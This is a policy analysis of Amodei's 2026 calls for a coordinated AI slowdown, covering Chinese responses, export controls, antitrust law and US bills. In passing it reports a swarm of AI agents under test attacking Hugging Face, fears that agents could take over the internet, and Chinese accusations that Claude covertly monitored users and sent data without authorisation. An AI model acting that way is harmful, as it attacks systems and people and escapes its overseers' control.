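Stan presented the commerce ministry's remark as a reply to Amodei, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry made it on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. The ministry was answering American announcements that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale. It called distillation a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had used it on Chinese models.

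In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures. But it also said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, and that China was willing to have "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality.

Asked about Amodei's essay, Guo, speaking for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI and served no one's interest, the Associated Press reported.

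The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, was harsher, accusing Amodei in an editorial of wanting to keep China out of the global system for governing AI. According to The Straits Times, the editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development. So even in a hostile editorial, the newspaper treated losing control of AI as a real danger.

In these September statements, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions and called for cooperation. They neither accepted nor rejected a joint slowdown, and they did not say whether China would limit its own models. Amodei may be right that China would refuse, but the statements do not prove it.

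The account Yuyuantantian came closest to setting terms. Officials often use it to signal policy, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Its post demanded that the United States first prove its companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wanted the two sides to decide together what counted as a security threat and what was merely competition. Otherwise, it argued, China would have to accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

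The United States could partly satisfy the demand for equal rules by adopting Amodei's proposals for American developers, such as embedded evaluators and a legal waiting period. That is a good reason to pass such laws before negotiations are complete. China could still add conditions, and the post may have been an opening position for the talks.

The post also accused Claude of covert monitoring and of sending data without authorisation. Whether or not this is true, people who believe it will not want American software checking their data centres. Bloomberg adds that Chinese officials fear someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. Amodei, meanwhile, asked Americans to imagine Mythos in Chinese hands. Each side's fear makes inspections harder to accept, but it also gives both sides something to gain from an agreement.

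### Suspicion of Anthropic's motives

Chinese researchers were more specific than the ministries about why they distrust Amodei. In a Global Times news report, Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models, which are challenging it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains political importance and a higher valuation by presenting AI as decisive for civilisation, but warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

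The Fudan analysis, published in June, makes the financial argument in more detail. Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock-market listing on 1 June, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. It published its post on pausing three days later and released two new models on 9 June. Fudan's analysts find only a vague willingness by Anthropic to slow its own development.

The analysts overstate the post by describing it as a call for developers to slow or pause, because Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued for having the option to do so. They report its main conditions accurately, including participation by several countries and effective verification. Anthropic has since delayed its own training by six weeks.

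Some Chinese researchers also have a different idea of what would make AI safe. Zhang quotes Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wants companies to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. That is hard to combine with a slowdown, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But open publication also makes Chinese research easier for outsiders to follow than the secret work of American companies. A verification system could use this openness, as long as Chinese developers kept publishing after signing an agreement.

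### Does asking for chip controls undermine a deal?

Amodei wants the United States to tighten export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy analyst, told Global Times that this was contradictory. Xiang said Amodei admits that pacing AI development globally needs China's cooperation, but also advocates restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead.

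Chinese critics had made a similar complaint in June, when Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised Anthropic's 2028 paper for recommending tougher measures against China instead of dialogue.

The two policies appear to be compatible. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed several arms-control treaties with it.

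The harder problem is that Amodei wants to control the same technology he wants to negotiate about. If the United States and China both froze their progress today, China would be stuck behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to win a deal that binds both countries.

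Whether that works depends on what happens to the controls after China signs. Suppose, with made-up values, that China ranks its options like this:

| China's option | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Race with free access to American chips | 60 |
| Slow down jointly, with controls lifted | 55 |
| Race under controls | 40 |
| Slow down jointly, with controls still in place | 35 |

Without controls, China would rather race (60) than slow down (55). If the United States has controls in place but promises to lift them as part of the deal, China would rather slow down (55) than race (40). If the controls stay whatever China does, it would again prefer the race (40) to the deal (35). Controls can therefore help bring about an agreement, but only if the United States is prepared to lift some of them in exchange.

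Amodei has not offered that. He wants to keep the controls in place while the two countries talk. He might reply that a verified agreement would remove much of the reason for the controls. If he said so publicly and specified which controls the United States would relax in return for which inspections, he would answer much of Xiang's objection.

Lifting the export controls would also carry the risk that China buys millions of American chips during a joint slowdown, then leaves the agreement and develops AI much faster than it could before. Selling access to chips in monitored data centres would be safer, because the seller could cut off that access.

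The export controls also affect verification. A Chinese company that has smuggled chips will not want to show them to an inspector, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for undeclared hardware. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which American suppliers cannot trace. But they limit how many chips China has in total, so a hidden stockpile is less dangerous. If the United States instead sold China chips that reported their location, it would know more about where China's computing power was but would have more of it to monitor.

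### The incident hotline

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline is useful in an emergency, but the agreement does not limit what either country builds or give either the right to inspect the other. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might take the break-in for a deliberate attack by the United States. American officials could use the hotline to explain quickly what had happened, and the two governments could help each other stop the agents.

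Most of Amodei's doubts don't apply to this kind of cooperation, because each country gains from a warning even if it expects the other to keep racing. Either could still lie about an incident or keep quiet. But some incidents leave traces that the other side can check, so over time each government could learn how often the other is truthful about embarrassing incidents.

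## When he says a coordinated slowdown or pause could happen

The hotline lets the two governments warn each other about accidents, but Amodei wants them to slow down together. He told ABC News in June 2026 that all the relevant developers would have to agree to a slowdown and that their agreement would have to be verifiable. In the September essay, he added that some coordination between companies would need government support. In his December post, he made China's participation a condition of any American pause.

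| Condition | Where he states it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant developers take part | ABC News interview; September essay | Heads of several American rivals support slower progress, but no federal law limits their speed |
| Others can check compliance | ABC News interview; September essay | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic; China and the United States cannot inspect each other's developers |
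| Governments make coordination between companies lawful | September essay | Unsettled; commentators disagree about whether companies need an exemption |
| China joins or is held back | June essay; December post | Hotline agreed, but no Chinese promise to slow down; export controls leak |

Congress alone could meet much of this list. A law limiting every American developer would cover most of the companies that matter without requiring an agreement among them. Amodei has much less control over China's part.

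### The July letter and the three steps

Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from staff at frontier developers. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported over 1,100 signatures on the day the letter appeared. Other signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

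The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI. People could sign that without believing anyone should slow down yet, which helps explain why senior staff from four competing companies signed it. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept a limit on their own work.

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in which each step needs more parties than the one before. The first step, embedded evaluators, needs only a single company. The second, common limits, needs all the developers in democratic countries, and the third, global coordination, needs governments that distrust each other. He wrote that the steps did not have to come strictly in this order.

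Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank. Evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation have no such power. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, but until they do, a developer that dislikes its evaluators' findings can ask them to leave.

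Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Whether it protects a leading company's commercial advantage depends on whether legislators also make the companies behind it wait. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and must wait 60 days before using its new model for research. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, the companies behind the leader do not wait, and the lead could shrink to about a month.

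### Why rivals cannot simply agree

American antitrust law exists largely to stop companies from agreeing to compete less. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn price-fixing and agreed limits on output whatever the justification, but they weigh the benefits and harms of other kinds of cooperation. Offenders can go to prison, and victims can claim three times their losses.

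In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. Felstead (2026) then warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

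A slowdown also tempts companies in the same way an ordinary cartel does. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to take customers from each other. If both cancel, each saves $10 billion and keeps roughly the same customers, who go without a better product. The slowdown might make everyone safer, but the companies would have a reason to want it even if it didn't.

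That suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to introduce them. The companies settled the case.

Public offers can also raise antitrust problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, an advertising company, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a competitor to end a price war. A chief executive who publicly offered to delay his next model if a rival delayed its own might face a similar complaint. Under antitrust law, a company may still slow down alone, and rivals may lobby together for a law that would slow them all. Amodei has mostly kept to those two options.

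Lawyers disagree about how much more the law should allow. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. One option it offered was that existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

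Existing law probably allows companies to share safety tests and report incidents to one another. A joint cap on research carries much more antitrust risk, because it limits what the companies produce. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. It did so in 2020 for the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. But a statute that set the pace directly would be better than an exemption or a sponsored agreement, because it would also bind unwilling companies, and the companies would not choose the terms.

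### Who supports him and who does not

Goertzel (2026) says in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Hassabis also endorsed the September essay, though more cautiously than Altman and Musk. OpenAI's support continued into the autumn, and Mowshowitz titled a section of his review of the November essay "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". So the heads of Anthropic's main American rivals all accept, at least in public, that slower progress could be good.

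Supporting a slowdown requires little of them until a rule binds them. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. An executive who would slow down if everyone else did has reason to support a general slowdown, but so does one who expects it never to happen.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, seems to suspect Amodei of setting impossible conditions for a slowdown so that he can look responsible without ever having to slow down. The words "precalculatedly abortive" in Goertzel's title suggest as much. One way to test this is to check whether Amodei tries to meet his own conditions. He has brought in evaluators and asked Congress for binding rules, which would be odd if he wanted the plan to fail. His record on China is weaker, since he has not said which export controls he would trade for a deal.

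The most prominent dissenter in the industry is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use. As early as June 2025, he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang thought companies should develop AI in the open if they wanted it to be safe.

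Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it does not give them time to fix those faults before the next model arrives. Huang also has a financial interest, because a slowdown or tighter export controls could reduce Nvidia's sales.

President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, but his administration produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the pledge on outside evaluators that Anthropic signed. In the November essay, Amodei welcomed the accord for promoting steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. It brings the rest of the industry closer to the first step of his plan, but because it is a pledge, Karpf's objection about penalties could apply to it.

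### From safety tests to speed limits

Amodei's demands for legislation grew quickly during 2026. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why he had previously asked for so little. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so he feared that early laws would impose useless paperwork and miss the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. He warned that minor requirements could consume 95% of a company's compliance effort.

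Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers.

Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four risks:

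- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

A government agency could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private evaluators. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable, with safeguards against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

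The comparison with aircraft is weak because a new aircraft endangers the public mainly when it flies, while an AI model can do damage before its developer releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still under test at OpenAI, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. Amodei had foreseen that he might need to ask for more. He wrote that the most powerful systems might come to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

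Five months later he asked for more, proposing five principles for legislation in the November essay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Risk assessment and testing build on the June proposal, and the evaluators come from the September essay. The speed limit is the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Under the last principle, the government could hold back a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities, even if the developer planned to use it only internally.

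Between those two essays, Anthropic was circulating a much more cautious bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

| Proposal (2026) | Who would check the models | When the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| June essay | An agency, or private evaluators that it authorises | If outside testing points to an unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
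| October bill | Evaluators who need no licence | If it shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| November essay | Outside evaluators, including some inside the companies | If safeguards lag behind capabilities, including before release |

Anthropic could defend the court requirement as the protection against arbitrary decisions that Amodei had asked for in June. But "imminent" is a poor standard for someone who wants to pace AI development, because the purpose of pacing is to act before the danger is imminent. A model that might help build an uncontrollable successor in six months would probably not meet that standard. Letting evaluators work without a licence also goes against the June essay, in which Amodei said the government should authorise and inspect them.

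The bill would also have overridden some state laws, which is awkward for a company that had helped to pass several of them. Anthropic answered that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, but this dealt with only part of the criticism. The November essay did more to address the rest, though it describes what Amodei wants rather than what his company is prepared to ask legislators for, which is in the draft bill. Anthropic may have judged that Congress would pass nothing stronger than a weak law, and so made concessions before its opponents had said anything.

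Members of Congress have since proposed going further than Anthropic's draft. Transformer counted three major proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.

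The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is closest to what Amodei now wants. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That would be too late for the danger Amodei describes most precisely, since he fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet by September 2027.

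### The December post

By December, Congress had not adopted Amodei's plan for the United States. In his post on X, he wrote that a global pause including China was worth trying for, although he thought China was very unlikely to join.

A small chance of success can justify an attempt that takes few resources. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that diplomacy has a 3% chance of producing a pause, and that a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 10 percentage points. Trying would then lower that chance by 0.3 points on average, equivalent to saving about 24 million of the world's eight billion people. Talks take very few resources by comparison, and the United States does not have to slow down while they continue. However, Amodei's pessimism may make talks less likely to succeed, since Chinese officials have less reason to make concessions to people who have already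 said they expect the talks to fail.

He thinks a global slowdown without a treaty is more realistic. The Express Tribune reported that he expects advanced democracies to introduce controls on AI, including security and export measures that constrain China. He also expects China to limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party.

News reports disagree about how much time this would gain. The Express Tribune reports that Amodei said a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two. EconoTimes reports that he described a gain of one or two years as an optimistic scenario without a treaty, and saw a smaller chance of gaining more.

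The number is easier to believe for a pause, since two years without frontier training would delay the next models by about two years. It is a lot to expect from regulation. Lifland expects the legal waiting period to gain only a few months, and Larsen and Dean expect about a year even from their cap on capabilities research. Democracies would therefore have to adopt something considerably tougher than the waiting period to gain the time Amodei hopes for through his preferred route.

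### What a slowdown without a treaty requires

China would have to slow down by nearly as much as the United States, or the American lead would run out. If American developers worked at half their normal speed, they would gain a year of delay after two years and two years after four. The table shows the fastest China could go for the United States to still be three months ahead at the end, assuming both countries have the same normal speed.

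| American lead at the start | China's maximum speed, to gain one year | China's maximum speed, to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 75% of normal | 63% of normal |
| 6 months | 63% of normal | 56% of normal |
| 3 months | 50% of normal | 50% of normal |

Even if the United States had a nine-month lead, then, China would have to slow down by at least a quarter. Some of that slowdown might happen automatically, because Chinese developers learn from American models. In the newsletter post *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Export controls might slow China further, and they do not need its consent. Anthropic took this view in its 2028 paper, describing America's task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

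American officials would also need to know how fast China was developing AI. Without an agreement they would have no inspectors, only satellites, spies and whatever Chinese companies chose to publish. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, they could have slowed down or become secretive. An American government that wrongly assumed secrecy might abandon its own restraint for no reason.

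Rivals have sometimes restrained themselves without a signed agreement. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. France took no part and exploded its first bomb in 1960. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. That is more time than Amodei hopes to gain, but a large nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a training run, so each government could be fairly confident that the others had stopped.

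Finally, China would still have to be willing to hold back under American pressure. A country that has lost access to the best chips may decide to put all the chips it still has into catching up. The two halves of Amodei's route could therefore work against each other, because tighter constraints from the democracies may make China less willing to slow down.

### Whether China would hold itself back

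Amodei's prediction that the Communist Party will see AI as a threat is plausible because the party has often put control ahead of growth. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before trading was to begin. In 2021 they limited children to about three hours of online gaming a week, at considerable cost to the games industry.

China's record on AI is less encouraging for Amodei. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require public chatbots to respect "core socialist values", but they exempt research that companies do not offer to the public. A government that feared what citizens might do with AI could protect itself by restricting their access, while its laboratories kept building more powerful models at the same pace.

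Amodei has also argued that AI would strengthen governments like China's, writing in June that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". Both statements can be true, since AI that the party controls would help it keep power, but AI it can't control might end its rule. His route to a coordinated slowdown therefore depends on Chinese leaders doubting that they can control their own AI, because they would have a strong reason to continue if they trusted their engineers.

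Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that China won't slow down until something frightens it. Amodei's own history supports this view, since he had known about the theoretical dangers for years but called for a slowdown only after the events of the summer. A Chinese official who knows less about the subject might need at least as large a shock.

But fear does not always lead to restraint. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who sees no point in slowing down alone, mourns the work he expects to lose to AI, but Zhang quotes him as writing, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

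So China's leaders would have to fear their own AI more than falling behind, and Amodei has given them reasons to fear both. In June he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Chinese leaders who believed that would hesitate to slow down voluntarily, whatever the risks of their own AI.

An accident in China might change the balance, but nobody should plan on one. It might come too late or be too destructive, and the Chinese government might blame a foreign attack. The United States could instead try to persuade Chinese officials with evidence, such as detailed accounts of how American models have misbehaved. The incident hotline could carry some of that information. Because American companies would be admitting embarrassing failures, the warnings might be more convincing than another essay about the dangers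 of China.

### A coalition of democracies or something wider

In the June essay, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules and defend one another against hostile AI. The coalition would draw in other countries by making membership more attractive and staying out less so. Ideally the whole world would eventually join, but if it did not, the coalition would be in a strong position to contain the regimes that remained outside.

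*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a paper from the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Tokyo, argues that this is too narrow. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, it says, governance "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". It calls for the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability, using methods that draw on decades of arms control. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

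The institute published this before the September essay, in which Amodei added global coordination to his plan. He still expects the United States and its allies to write the rules first and negotiate with China afterwards. The Chinese government might see even sensible rules as terms of surrender if it had no part in writing them. It also wants the two sides to decide together what counts as a security threat, so it might be more receptive to a wider forum.

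The United Nations has difficulties with speed and power. Its members did adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 after only a few months of negotiation, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. An AI treaty joined by 120 countries but not the United States or China would not slow any frontier model, because those are the two governments that can impose limits on training.

Other countries matter more for enforcement. Chinese companies reportedly train models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and a coalition confined to established democracies might leave out some of the governments that could stop them. Those governments will want something in return, such as access to the best models or a say in the standards. Amodei's June plan offers the benefits of membership to countries that are "less naturally aligned" but prepared to meet the coalition's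 standards. The institute would let such countries help write the standards, which may be necessary to persuade them to inspect profitable data centres for a slowdown led by others.
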